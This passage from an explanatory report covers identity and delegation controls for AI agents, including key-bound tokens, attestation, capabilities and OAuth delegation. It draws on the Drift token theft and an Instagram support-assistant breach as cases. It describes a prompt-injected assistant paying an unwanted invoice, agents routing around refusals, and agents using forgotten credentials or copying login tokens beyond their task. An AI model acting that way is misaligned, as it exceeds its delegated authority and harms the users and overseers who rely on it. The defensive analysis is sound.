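Because AI agents take so many actions, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. Van der Meulen (2026), a security analyst at Elastic, described an audit of 13 million tool calls by coding agents. If nearly all were harmless, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 130,000 false alarms. Agents may also be raising the false-alarm rate, since Sophos found that rules that once fired almost exclusively on malicious activity now fire on harmless agents too.

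When a permission system acts on these alarms, each false alarm blocks legitimate work. If a task takes 100 actions and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly refused, the system will interrupt 63% of such tasks at least once. Some agents will respond by trying another route, as Codex did, which will make them look even more like intruders.

The figure of ten malicious actions in a million is an assumption. Judging actions in groups also reduces the number of false alarms for each real one. If the million actions form 10,000 sessions of 100 actions each, and all ten malicious actions fall in the same session, a detector that judges whole sessions with the same accuracy raises about 100 false alarms for one real one, a tenth of the earlier ratio. Longer sequences also tend to contain more evidence. Schonlau and colleagues found that longer blocks made intruders somewhat easier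 to recognise. But judging a whole session means waiting until it ends, which is too late to stop a payment made during it.

### What behaviour still catches

Plenty of attackers are careless or don't know which detector they face. In the Unix experiment, the four methods that Schonlau and colleagues compared most closely often all caught or all missed the same intruder, which suggests that some intruders are easy to spot. Speed can also reveal an automated attacker. Elastic Security Labs described an AI-run intrusion into four Amazon cloud accounts that included 56 requests in 141 milliseconds, far faster than a person could type them. Six detection rules each caught part of that intrusion, but it still lasted 16 days.

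Elastic Security Labs also claimed that every stage of the Hugging Face breach, in which AI agents broke into a company that hosts AI models, matched rules it had already released. This is a vendor's assessment made after the event, and it doesn't show that anyone would have distinguished alarms from those rules from false ones at the time.

A better argument for behavioural rules is that they don't have to identify attackers. A company can decide that no coding agent may read saved passwords, whatever the reason. Blocking an agent that tries to read them for a legitimate purpose is then not a false alarm, because the agent has broken the rule, so the base-rate problem disappears. In a case that Elastic reviewed, the coding agent Cursor tried to copy login tokens out of a Mac's password store, and the laptop's security software stopped it without having to establish who or what had prompted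 the attempt.

Such a rule causes little disruption if authorised agents rarely need the forbidden action. A company that stops GStack from decrypting browser data loses part of its browser automation or has to find a safer way to log the agent in. But Ruth can't forbid her assistant to pay invoices, because she installed it to do that.

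## Proving which program is asking

Ruth's bank can't tell the four payments apart by their content, but it can demand proof that a request comes from her assistant. This proof can expose an impostor, but not a hijacked or overreaching assistant that uses its own credentials. Methods of identifying a program therefore differ mainly in which impostors they keep out. Impostors that run on Ruth's laptop beside the assistant are harder to keep out than those that copy its credentials to another computer.

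### Tokens that work for anyone

The access token in Ruth's payment came from OAuth, a standard that many online services use when a customer connects another company's program to an account. The bank often also issues a refresh token, which the assistant exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires.

When a bearer token arrives, the bank checks that it issued the token, that the token is still valid and that it covers payments. Passing these checks proves only that the sender has a copy of the token, so all four origins of the Dunmore payment pass them, including the impostor.

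In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from NIST, the US government's standards institute, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn that bearer tokens and static API keys (fixed strings that a service issues to programs) do not prove identity. People often leave these credentials in configuration files and logs, where other programs can read them. *AI Identity*, a survey of the field by Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), cites an industry finding that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys. A service that receives a shared key can't tell which of the organisation's agents is calling.

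### A payment with a key-bound token

A token is much less useful to a thief if using it also requires a secret that never leaves the assistant's computer. Public-key cryptography makes this possible. A program creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it can give to anyone. Only the private key can produce signatures that the public key verifies.

Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specified how to tie an OAuth token to such a pair of keys. Their specification is RFC 9449, one of the numbered documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. If Ruth's bank and assistant used DPoP, the payment would go like this:

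1. When Ruth connects the assistant to the bank, the assistant creates a key pair. The private key stays in the laptop's security chip, which signs on request but never releases the key.
2. The assistant asks the bank for a token and attaches a proof, a short signed message that includes the public key. The bank verifies the signature and issues a token that contains a hash of that public key. (A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data.)
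3. To pay Dunmore, the assistant writes a new proof. It includes the type of request, the web address at the bank, the time, an identifier that the assistant has never used before, and a hash of the token. If the bank has sent the assistant a nonce, an unpredictable value chosen by the bank, the proof includes that too. The chip signs the proof.
4. The assistant sends the payment details, the token and the proof together.
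5. The bank verifies the signature and confirms that the public key in the proof matches the one recorded in the token. It compares the request type, address, token hash and nonce with what it expects, and checks that the proof is recent. It refuses the request if any check fails. It can also keep a list of recent identifiers and refuse a proof that arrives twice.

A thief who has copied only the token can't produce the proof in step 3. Each proof soon expires, and it doesn't work with a different token or web address. The nonce stops someone who controls the program from signing proofs with future times for use on another machine. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who does this to get around the bank's audit controls.

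The proof does not include the amount or the payee. Fett and colleagues designed it to cover only a small part of the request to keep the method simple, and they rely on the encrypted connection to protect the rest. The bank can therefore use the proof to confirm that the holder of the key sent a payment request, but not which payment Ruth wanted.

RFC 8705, an IETF standard from 2020, achieves a similar result through mutual TLS, a form of the protocol that encrypts web connections. Normally only the server proves its identity, using a certificate, which is a signed statement that links a name to a public key. In mutual TLS the client also presents a certificate, and signs part of the exchange that opens the connection. The bank then checks that the certificate matches the hash in the token. Because the client's proof is part of setting up the connection, an attacker can't copy it and attach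 it to another request. But client certificates are awkward for people to use in browsers, which is one reason DPoP exists.

Both methods distinguish the real assistant from an impostor on another computer, but neither is reliable against an impostor on the same laptop. The malicious program that came with the font can't take the key out of the chip, but it may be able to request a signature from the chip, as the assistant does. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that DPoP no longer guarantees security once an attacker can run code in the client's environment.

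### Deciding who may use the key

The bank can't tell which program asked the chip to sign, because it receives a valid signature either way. Something on the laptop has to identify the program.

One solution is to give the assistant its own operating-system account and reserve its files and keys for that account. The account label on a process proves only which account the process belongs to. That is enough to distinguish the assistant from the font program, which runs under Ruth's account, as long as the font program has not obtained administrator rights. The system also logs the assistant's actions under the assistant's account instead of Ruth's. This setup is less convenient for Ruth, who has to grant the new account access to her mail and every folder the assistant needs. NIST observes that people commonly run agents under their own local accounts because it is quicker.

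Code signing can distinguish programs within one account. A software publisher computes a hash of a program and signs the hash with a private key. Before installing or starting the program, the operating system recomputes the hash and checks it against the signature. A match proves that the file has not changed since someone with the publisher's key signed it. macOS, for example, can release a stored secret only to programs that carry a particular developer's signature, which would keep the assistant's token away from the font program. The bank cannot see the result of this check, because it takes place on the laptop.

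Companies that run thousands of programs on rented servers need an automatic way to identify each one, called workload identity. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a widely used standard for this, and SPIRE is software that implements it. When a program requests an identity, a SPIRE helper on the same machine uses the operating system to identify the calling process. It then compares properties of that process, such as the account it runs under or the packaged software it was started from, with descriptions that an administrator has registered. If they match, the program receives a short-lived certificate with a name such as "spiffe://bakery.example/invoice-agent".

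The certificate proves that a process fitting the registered description was running on a known machine when it asked. An impostor that doesn't fit the description gets no certificate, and there is no permanent password for it to find in a configuration file. Otsuka and colleagues note that SPIFFE "authenticates the container and not the content", meaning it identifies the running process but doesn't guarantee what it will do next.

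Attestation gives a remote server, such as a bank's, evidence about the code on another computer. The server sends a nonce, and trusted hardware in the other computer returns a signed statement containing the nonce and a hash of the software, measured when the software started. The server checks that the signing key belongs to genuine hardware and that the hash is on its list of acceptable versions. If the hardware also restricts the assistant's private key to that version, neither a different program nor a modified copy of the assistant can use the key, even on the same laptop. The bank would have to decide which versions to accept and update its list whenever the assistant's developer released a new one.

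### A genuine signature on a malicious update

Signatures and hashes establish where code came from and whether it has changed. They can reveal little about what the code does, as an attack on SolarWinds, a US software company, showed.

SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that many large organisations used to monitor their networks. Intruders broke into the system the company used to build its software from source code. Whenever that system built Orion, their malware replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, then restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the finished program as it signed every release. It released the affected updates between March and June 2020, and estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed them. The backdoor lay dormant for up to two weeks before contacting its operators, and it disguised its traffic as Orion's normal reports. The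 security company FireEye, itself a victim, made the attack public that December.

Every computer that checked the signature on the malicious version of Orion correctly confirmed that SolarWinds had published the file and that nobody had altered it since. But SolarWinds didn't know it had signed malicious code. Attestation would have had the same weakness, because the malicious version was the official release and its hash would have matched. Independently rebuilding Orion from the company's stored source code might have revealed the difference, but customers had no means of doing so.

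Like Ruth's hijacked assistant, Orion was a genuine program that had started acting on someone else's behalf. The intruders had to change Orion's code to do this, whereas a prompt injection doesn't require changing the code.

### Signed requests on the open web

Websites that have no prior relationship with an agent usually identify it by its user-agent string, which the visiting program can set to any name. Web Bot Auth, which an IETF working group took up in 2025, uses a cryptographic signature instead. The company that operates an agent publishes public keys on its own domain. The agent signs parts of each request, including the site's name and an expiry time, and indicates where to find the key. The site fetches the key and verifies the signature. OpenAI adopted the method for its ChatGPT agent in 2025.

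A valid signature proves that the sender holds a key belonging to the named operator. It separates OpenAI's agent from a program that merely claims to be that agent. But a great many people use the same service, and the signature covers all of them equally, so it doesn't identify the user or reveal what she asked for. (Whether a site should accept an agent that it has correctly identified is a separate question, about the rights of the site's owner.)

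Web Bot Auth also works only if the agent identifies itself. An agent that logs in with Ruth's password looks like Ruth to the site. NIST considers consumer services harder to protect than companies' internal systems because it may be hard for a service to distinguish an agent from a person who has shared her password.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, sells software for sales teams. Many of these companies connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and each connection had OAuth tokens.

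In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, Salesloft traced the attack to its account on GitHub, a service for storing code, which the intruders used between March and June 2025. They then got into Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and obtained the customers' tokens. The safety of customers' Salesforce data therefore depended on Salesloft's cloud as well, although, as SpecterOps points out in *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), most customers probably thought of Drift as just another approved Salesforce app.

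In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the attack, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the thief used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August. The thief exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The thief did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce itself, because the tokens were genuine.

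Cloudflare (2025), a network services company and one of the victims, published a detailed timeline. The thief logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with a stolen Drift credential on 12 August and explored its contents at times over the following days. On 17 August the thief logged in from a new network address at 11:11:23 (UTC), started a bulk export 33 seconds later, finished it in just over three minutes, and deleted the record of the export job at 11:15:42. Cloudflare noticed nothing until Salesforce and Salesloft notified it on 23 August. It reconstructed the theft from other logs and found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen text.

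Harika (2025), in *The Salesloft Drift OAuth Supply-Chain Attack*, argues that the tokens made the thief's queries indistinguishable from the chatbot's. That was true of the check on the token, but the logs contained several differences:

- The requests came from unusual network addresses. Many belonged to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are.
- Some of the thief's programs supplied telltale names. One called itself "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0".
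- The thief exported support cases in bulk and then deleted the job.
- At one customer of the security company Darktrace, an account logged in through Drift from a rare address while its user was active somewhere else, as Foulger (2026), in *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident*, reported.

At a second Darktrace customer, the sequence from login to deletion took less than a minute. Darktrace's software recommended disabling the account, but the customer had set it to wait for a person to confirm. A more careful thief could have copied the name of Drift's usual software and exported the data slowly. The network address would have been harder to fake, because Salesforce's replies have to reach the sender.

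According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident*, the thief tried a stolen token against Okta, an identity company that also used Drift, and failed because Okta accepted such connections only from approved network addresses. Few companies had this control. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that setting up these restrictions is laborious and requires information from every supplier. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* describes a similar theft of tokens from another supplier that autumn, which also failed to reach Okta's data. These are Okta's own accounts of its defences, though Cloudflare also recommended address restrictions after the Drift breach.

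The other mechanisms would have had mixed success against this thief:

| Mechanism | Would it have stopped the thief? |
|---|---|
| Key-bound tokens (DPoP or mutual TLS) | Yes, if the thief could neither copy the private keys nor make Drift's systems sign. No, if the keys were stored beside the tokens. |
| Workload identity or attestation | Only if Salesforce had demanded it from Drift's servers with every connection, and the thief could not run code on those servers. |
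| Web Bot Auth | Only if Salesforce had required the signatures and Drift's signing key had stayed out of reach. |
| Code signing | No. Salesforce received requests over the network and never ran or inspected the program that sent them. |
| A separate account for the agent | No. Drift had its own account in Cloudflare's Salesforce system, and the thief used it. |

Salesloft's public statements don't give enough detail to settle the first row. When CyberScoop reported on them, the company had not explained how the intruders entered Drift's cloud environment or obtained the tokens. Keys in separate hardware would have made the token database useless to intruders who had only copied it, but intruders who controlled Drift's running software could have used the keys without removing them from the hardware.

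Drift's separate account did help afterwards, because investigators knew whose activity to examine and Cloudflare could disable the account without locking out its own staff. An address restriction would not help Ruth's bank distinguish the assistant from the program that came from the font, since both send their requests from the same laptop.

### Why identity reveals less about an AI agent

Identifying a conventional bill-paying program also reveals roughly what it will do, because its code contains the steps. An AI assistant runs the same code and the same model whether it is summarising mail, paying an invoice or leaking a customer list. Only the text in its context differs. A bank that verifies the assistant's identity therefore learns much less about the request.

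Otsuka and colleagues separate several meanings of an AI agent's identity. It can refer to the model, meaning its weights (the numbers produced by training), or to the configuration, which includes the developer's instructions and the available tools. It can also refer to a running process or to the authority that someone has delegated to that process. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run many instances at once, and the weights don't distinguish one instance from another. Two instances of the same model can also have entirely different jobs.

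A developer could extend attestation to cover the configuration. The hardware would then sign a hash of the standing instructions along with the hash of the program, and a server could detect whether an attacker had edited the instructions. But the assistant's context also contains new emails and changes after every tool call, so no one can list its acceptable hashes in advance.

Descriptions that agents or their developers supply are even weaker evidence. A model card, for example, is a developer's description of a model's training, intended uses and test results. Otsuka and colleagues point out that it gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model running is the one described. Signing a description prevents other people from altering it, but the signer may still have written something false.

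Suppose Ruth's bank adopts all of these measures. The assistant has its own account, its developer has signed the code, hardware attests to which version is running, and the chip signs a fresh proof for each payment. The hidden text in Dunmore's message then causes the assistant to pay. Every check passes because the information it verifies is correct. The bank has strong evidence that the assistant sent the request, but none that Ruth wanted it. Security guidance reported by Enterprise Security Tech describes the same problem in companies, where a compromised agent may approve payments or change contracts while appearing legitimate in the audit logs.

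Key binding can stop some overreach by authorised agents. NIST warns that an agent looking for a way to finish its task may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. An authorised assistant that uses another program's token is impersonating that program, and key binding can stop it for the same reason it stops a thief. An assistant that overreaches using only its own credentials still passes the check.

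A system still needs to know which program is asking so that it can apply the right limits and cut off the right program. If the assistant has its own credential, Ruth can give it a lower payment limit than her own or revoke its access without changing her password. After the Drift theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August 2025, which ended the thief's access through those tokens at every customer.

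### Standards in late 2026

The basic methods for identifying programs are mature, but standards bodies are still working out how to apply them to AI agents. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outlined a possible NIST project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which would build on existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE. They asked the public what counts as strong authentication for an agent, whether its identity should last for one task or stay fixed, and whether that identity should be tied to particular hardware. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a talk planned for November.

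In its August post, NIST said practical guidance was still to come. It recommended giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, linked to the user or system that operates it, and using short-lived tokens with narrow permissions. It listed DPoP as a way to prevent many kinds of token theft.

The IETF has finished specifications for OAuth, mutual TLS binding and DPoP. Its WIMSE working group is developing standards for workload identity across different systems. AIMS, an individual proposal submitted to that group, combines existing standards into a design for AI agents, but its security sections were still unwritten when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April 2026. They rated SPIFFE and WIMSE ready for use in identifying programs, and noted that neither decides what a program may do.

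The OpenID Foundation maintains widely used login standards. In March, the threat-modelling subgroup of its community group on identity management for AI prepared the foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), on the security of AI agents. In another paper, reported on by Biometric Update, the foundation argued that agents able to act on their own need their own credentials, permissions and audit trails. Such credentials can also name the user for whom an agent acts, and so record delegation as well as identity.

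Personal assistants like Ruth's are further from a settled standard than agents inside companies. Booth and colleagues limited NIST's initial project to companies' own systems, where administrators can control both the agent and what it connects to. They left agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is studying how to give agents credentials linked to their users' identities, but NIST said in August that this work was at an early stage.

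## Recording on whose behalf an agent acts

Many programs act for more than one person. A company's shared assistant may answer hundreds of employees, and a bank's server moves money for every customer. Verifying such a program's identity isn't enough to decide whether to allow a request, because the decision also depends on whom the program is acting for. A permission system can record that person as well as the program. A mishap from the 1970s shows what can go wrong if it doesn't.

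### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told what he called a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. The compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, was in a directory named SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file for its debugging information.

The engineers also wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they had the compiler write usage statistics to a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a permission called "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing records, in (SYSX)BILL.

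One customer learned the name of the billing file, (SYSX)BILL, and gave it as the destination for his debugging information. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had home files license. The compiler then overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had the right to write in SYSX, so the operating system applied its rule correctly. But the customer who chose the file had no right to overwrite it. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, its own license and the customer who ran it, and couldn't indicate which one it was using.

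The obvious repairs don't work well. If the compiler rejected every file in SYSX, it would block customers with legitimate access to that directory. If it rejected (SYSX)BILL by name, somebody would have to update it for every other sensitive file. Hardy pointed out that the code for writing debugging information was correct until the engineers gave the compiler a new permission.

Tymshare then let programs choose between their own authority and the customer's before opening a file. If a program chose the customer's authority, its request to open (SYSX)BILL would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and some permissions didn't involve files.

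### Joining a file's name to the right to use it

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify an object and authorise the holder to use it. Anyone can type the name "(SYSX)BILL", but a program can't make up a capability, because the operating system controls how programs obtain them.

In a capability system, the engineers would give the compiler a capability for writing to (SYSX)STAT. A customer who wanted debugging information would pass the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it. The compiler would use the engineers' capability to write statistics and the customer's to write debugging information. A customer who was not allowed to write to (SYSX)BILL would have no capability for that file to pass on, so the compiler could not overwrite it for him.

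This approach needs no list of sensitive files, and it works for any number of customers. Hardy reported that his capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists, although he had expected capabilities to take up a lot of storage. He worked for a company that had built such a system, so he wasn't a neutral judge.

Capabilities could protect Ruth too. If she asks for a summary of her mail and the assistant receives only a capability for reading mail, hidden text in a message can't make it pay anyone. Similarly, the overreaching assistant, which Ruth had asked only for a list of invoices, couldn't have paid anyone if it had received only the capability it needed to list them.

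### An agent that holds several capabilities

Capabilities help much less when the task requires the same power that an attacker wants to use. Suppose Ruth asks the assistant to pay the week's invoices, and it holds one capability for paying Dunmore and another for paying her flour supplier. An attacker hides text in an email claiming that Dunmore is owed another £900. The assistant then uses the capability it already holds to pay Dunmore the extra £900.

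The compiler would not have this problem, because its programmers decided in advance which capability it would use for each kind of output, and no customer could make it use the wrong one. An AI agent chooses between its capabilities after reading text, some of which an attacker may have written.

Whether the assistant still counts as a confused deputy depends on the definition. A post in *Confused Deputy*, an online discussion of capability systems, says Hardy's attack requires that the file's name not carry the authority to use the file and that the program's own permission apply implicitly. Capabilities remove both conditions. But the assistant has still done the harm that matters to Ruth by using her authority for somebody who has none.

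A defender of capabilities can rightly answer that the assistant's were too broad, since a capability to pay Dunmore £1,840 once would have stopped the extra £900. But somebody has to decide on each capability before the assistant needs it, and Ruth may have hired the assistant to avoid going through the invoices.

### "Says", "speaks for" and quoting

Another approach keeps the access list but allows its entries to describe a program acting for a person. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (1993), in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, developed a logic for this. Their principals include people, machines and cryptographic keys, and "says" covers any statement or request that the system can attribute to a principal. The main expressions are:

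- "A says s" means that A has made the statement or request s.
- "A controls s" means that if A says s, then s holds. For a request, this means that the server will carry it out when A makes it.
- "A speaks for B" means that whatever A says, B says too.
- "B quoting A says s" means that B says that A says s.
- "B for A says s" means that B quotes A and that A has delegated authority to B.

The bank's access list for the bakery's account has two entries, "Ruth" and "the assistant for Ruth", so the bank will pay Dunmore £1,840 if the request comes from either one. The bank also treats requests signed with a certain key as coming from the assistant.

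Suppose the assistant signs a message that contains only the request:

1. The key says s.
2. The key speaks for the assistant, so the assistant says s.
3. The list has no entry for the assistant acting by itself, so the bank refuses.

Now suppose that the assistant signs the message "Ruth says s":

1. The key says that Ruth says s.
2. The assistant therefore says that Ruth says s, which is the same as "the assistant quoting Ruth says s".
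3. Ruth earlier signed a certificate stating that the assistant may act for her. The bank verifies her signature, and it trusts her to decide who acts for her.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give "the assistant for Ruth says s".
5. That entry is on the list, so the bank pays.

The certificate matters because any program can claim to quote Ruth. A server can put "the assistant quoting Ruth" on its list without requiring a certificate, but Abadi and colleagues considered this unsatisfactory in general.

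Quoting also handles Hardy's case. The request "The compiler says: write to (SYSX)STAT" succeeds because the compiler has that right, but the request "The compiler quoting the customer says: write to (SYSX)BILL" fails because no entry gives the customer that right. The compiler can quote any number of customers, so it isn't limited to two authorities.

However, "the assistant says that Ruth says s" does not imply "Ruth says s". To derive that, the bank would have to assume that Ruth made every request the assistant attributes to her. This was a reasonable assumption about the compiler, whose code could pass on the customer's file name unchanged. But a hijacked assistant can quote Ruth as asking for a payment she never mentioned, and the five steps will still succeed.

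The logic can also describe longer chains. If the assistant passes work to a bookkeeping program, the requester becomes "the bookkeeper for (the assistant for Ruth)". A server can then consider every member of the chain. For example, it can refuse to let a workstation that it knows to be malicious read a user's files, even if she has logged in there. This flexibility takes a lot of computation. Abadi and colleagues concluded that deciding such requests takes exponential time in a fairly general form of the problem. Their logic also leaves out time, so it can't represent an expired approval.

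### One token with two names

OAuth, the standard behind the assistant's access token, has a simpler way to record delegation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) specifies how a program can exchange existing tokens for a new one. The assistant sends the bank's authorisation server a "subject token" representing Ruth and an "actor token" representing the assistant. The server checks both and issues a token for the payment service.

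RFC 8693, an IETF specification, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. When an assistant uses a payment service for Ruth, the new token names only Ruth under impersonation, so the service can't tell the assistant from her, while under delegation it names both. The "act" field identifies the acting program, and the "may_act" field identifies who may act for the subject.

Two names still don't limit what the assistant may do. Ordinary OAuth tokens express limits as "scopes", short labels such as "payments". RFC 9396, a 2023 standard for rich authorisation requests, replaces or supplements the label with a structured description of what the program wants to do. A token that combines the two standards might contain:

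```
{
  "iss": "bank-login",
  "aud": "bank-payments",
  "exp": 1791374400,
  "sub": "ruth",
  "act": { "sub": "bakery-assistant" },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "payment",
    "payee": "Dunmore",
    "max_amount": "1840.00",
    "currency": "GBP",
    "reference": "Invoice 2217"
  }]
}
```

The first three fields give the server that issued the token, the service that should accept it and the time it expires, in seconds since the start of 1970. The next fields identify Ruth and the assistant acting for her, and give the details of the permission. The issuing server signs the whole token, so the assistant can't change the payee or raise the limit. If the assistant requests £1,900, the payment service refuses. The service also has to keep a record of the payments it has made, or the assistant could use the same token to pay the invoice twice.

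If the assistant passes the work to a bookkeeping program, the "act" field can name that program and contain a second "act" field that names the assistant. Under RFC 8693, only the current actor counts when a service decides whether to allow a request. Earlier actors are listed only for information.

The bank can show Ruth the payee and amount before it issues the token. It then has her approval for this specific payment, which is much better evidence than a general permission. But Ruth may prefer to approve a range of payments at once, such as payments of up to £2,000 to any registered supplier. In that case the token would also cover the payment that a hijacked assistant makes to Dunmore.

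These standards were not written for today's chains of AI agents. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, April 2026) proposes a common way to represent acting programs, because existing specifications don't represent them consistently across token types. It is an individual draft, not an adopted standard.

### Limits that a holder can't remove

With token exchange, the assistant must contact a server to get a narrower token. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are tokens that the holder can narrow without contacting anyone. They use the message authentication codes described earlier, and each code is the key for the next.

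Suppose the bank has a secret key k, and write MAC(k, m) for the code computed from the key k and the message m. The bank and then Ruth's banking app calculate:

*t₀ = MAC(k, "payments from the bakery's account")*

*t₁ = MAC(t₀, "payee must be Dunmore")*

*t₂ = MAC(t₁, "amount must not exceed £1,840")*

The bank computes t₀ and gives it to the app. The app adds the two limits and gives the assistant the three messages and t₂, but not t₀ or t₁. To request a payment, the assistant sends the messages and t₂ to the bank with its request. The bank recomputes the chain from k and checks that the result is t₂. It then checks that the payment respects both limits.

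The assistant can add its own limit, for example before passing the macaroon to another program, because that takes only t₂ and the new message. To remove the limit on the amount, it would need t₁, which it can't feasibly work out from t₂.

This protection depends on who adds the limits. If the assistant had received t₀ and added the limits itself, it could keep a copy of t₀ and later use that copy without them. A basic macaroon is also a bearer token, so a thief can use it, but only within its limits. Macaroons can include a condition that another service must confirm, such as that the holder has logged in.

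### Delegation tokens for AI agents

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed a system that gives an online service three things to check:

- A user ID token represents the person. It comes from an OpenID provider, a service such as Google that confirms people's identities to other sites.
- An agent ID token describes the AI agent. It can include a unique identifier, the agent's capabilities and its known limitations.
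- A delegation token states that this person has authorised this agent. The person signs it, and it contains references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes. It can also set limits and an expiry time, and summarise the agent's goal.

The service verifies that all three belong together before it grants access. The delegation token carries the user's signature, unlike a token that the agent's developer fills in, so the service can confirm the delegation without relying on the agent's claim.

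South and colleagues also distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as "read this folder". They recommend resource limits as the foundation because ordinary software can enforce them reliably, whereas tasks are often too open-ended to define as a set of operations. A user would describe the limits in plain language, a language model would translate them into formal rules, and the user would check the result.

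South and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The model may mistranslate the user's words without her noticing. A prompt injection may influence the translation. Frequent requests for approval can make people click "yes" without reading. The OpenID provider could track which services a person's agents use. They left it to future work to evaluate how robustly language models translate such limits.

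The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common way to connect AI agents to outside tools. South and colleagues considered it useful but too limited for delegation, because it offered communication and optional access controls without broader identity management. Its later versions include authorisation rules based on OAuth. The June 2025 version covers tool servers that an agent reaches over the web, and it remains optional. Where a tool server uses it:

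- The agent's software must say which server it wants a token for.
- The server must reject tokens that were meant for a different server.
- The server must not forward the agent's token to another service. If it needs that service, it has to obtain a separate token.

Suppose Ruth's assistant also uses a calendar tool. Under these rules, the calendar's operator can't take the token it receives and use it at the bank. This prevents one type of confused deputy, in which a service accepts a token that the token's owner gave to someone else for another purpose. The rules don't stop a hijacked assistant that sends the right token to the right server.

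### Password resets for anyone who asked

A 2026 attack closely resembles Hardy's story. Attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI support assistant that Meta, Instagram's owner, used to help people who were locked out. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that users could ask the assistant to email them a password reset link.

The system should have checked that the email address belonged to the account, but a bug kept it from doing so properly. An attacker could name someone else's account, supply his own address and receive the link. He could then choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

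The attackers didn't need an elaborate prompt. Whittaker (2026) reported in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that they simply asked the assistant. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), they also seem to have disguised their location to match the account holder's, because the assistant relied on location when deciding whether to help.

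The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected by the breach, which began on 17 April and which Meta discovered on 31 May. Whittaker described this figure as a minimum. However, Meta called its count for Nebraska an upper bound because some owners may have accessed their accounts legitimately, and the same probably applies to the total. Engadget also reported early on that two-factor authentication had not protected the accounts, but Meta's letter contradicts this.

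This fits the description of a confused deputy, although Meta did not call it one. The recovery system had the authority to reset passwords for other people's accounts, and the attacker did not. He supplied the name of an account, much as Tymshare's customer had supplied "(SYSX)BILL", and the system used its own authority to do what he asked.

Meta wrote that the assistant had worked as intended and that the bug was in a separate part of the code. If so, a language model better at spotting suspicious requests might have caught some of the attackers, but the missing check was a comparison of two email addresses, which ordinary software can do every time.

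Tymshare's operating system could identify which customer was running the compiler. But someone who is locked out of Instagram can't log in to prove who he is, so the system has no reliable record of whom the assistant is acting for. Sending the link only to the address on file avoids this problem, because the link goes to the owner's mailbox no matter who asked for it. Meta said it would fix the check before relaunching the tool.

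### A valid delegation and an unwanted payment

Suppose Ruth's bank records delegation perfectly, and the token permits payments of up to £2,000 to registered suppliers. If the hijacked assistant asks to pay Dunmore £1,840, the bank finds that Ruth has authorised the assistant to act for her and that the payment is within the limits.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, argue that neither authentication nor delegation is enough to establish that a particular request is authorised. They propose that an agent attach a zero-knowledge proof to each request, showing that the request satisfies the relevant policy. Such a proof convinces the recipient that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. The agent could therefore show that a payment was within Ruth's limits without disclosing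 the limits.

The prototype implements only part of this design, and doesn't yet tie the proof to the circumstances in which the agent makes the request. Even a complete version would prove only that the request satisfies the policy. If the policy is "registered suppliers, up to £2,000", the hijacked assistant can still produce a valid proof.

Ruth may also be legally responsible for the payment. South and colleagues cite the doctrine of apparent authority, under which a person can be responsible for an agent's actions if others could reasonably believe that she had authorised them. They note that it's uncertain how courts will apply such doctrines to AI agents. A signed delegation would make it easier for the bank to show that the assistant was acting for Ruth, even if she had asked it only to summarise her mail that morning.

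## Representing what the user intended

A valid delegation leaves open whether Ruth wanted this particular payment. To decide that, a permission system needs some record of her intent, a word that people use for at least three things when they discuss AI agents:

- the user's request, meaning what she asked for on this occasion, such as "summarise my mail"
- the declared purpose of a deployment, meaning the job for which someone set the agent up, such as handling the bakery's bills
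- a motive inside the agent, meaning whatever in the model leads it to act.

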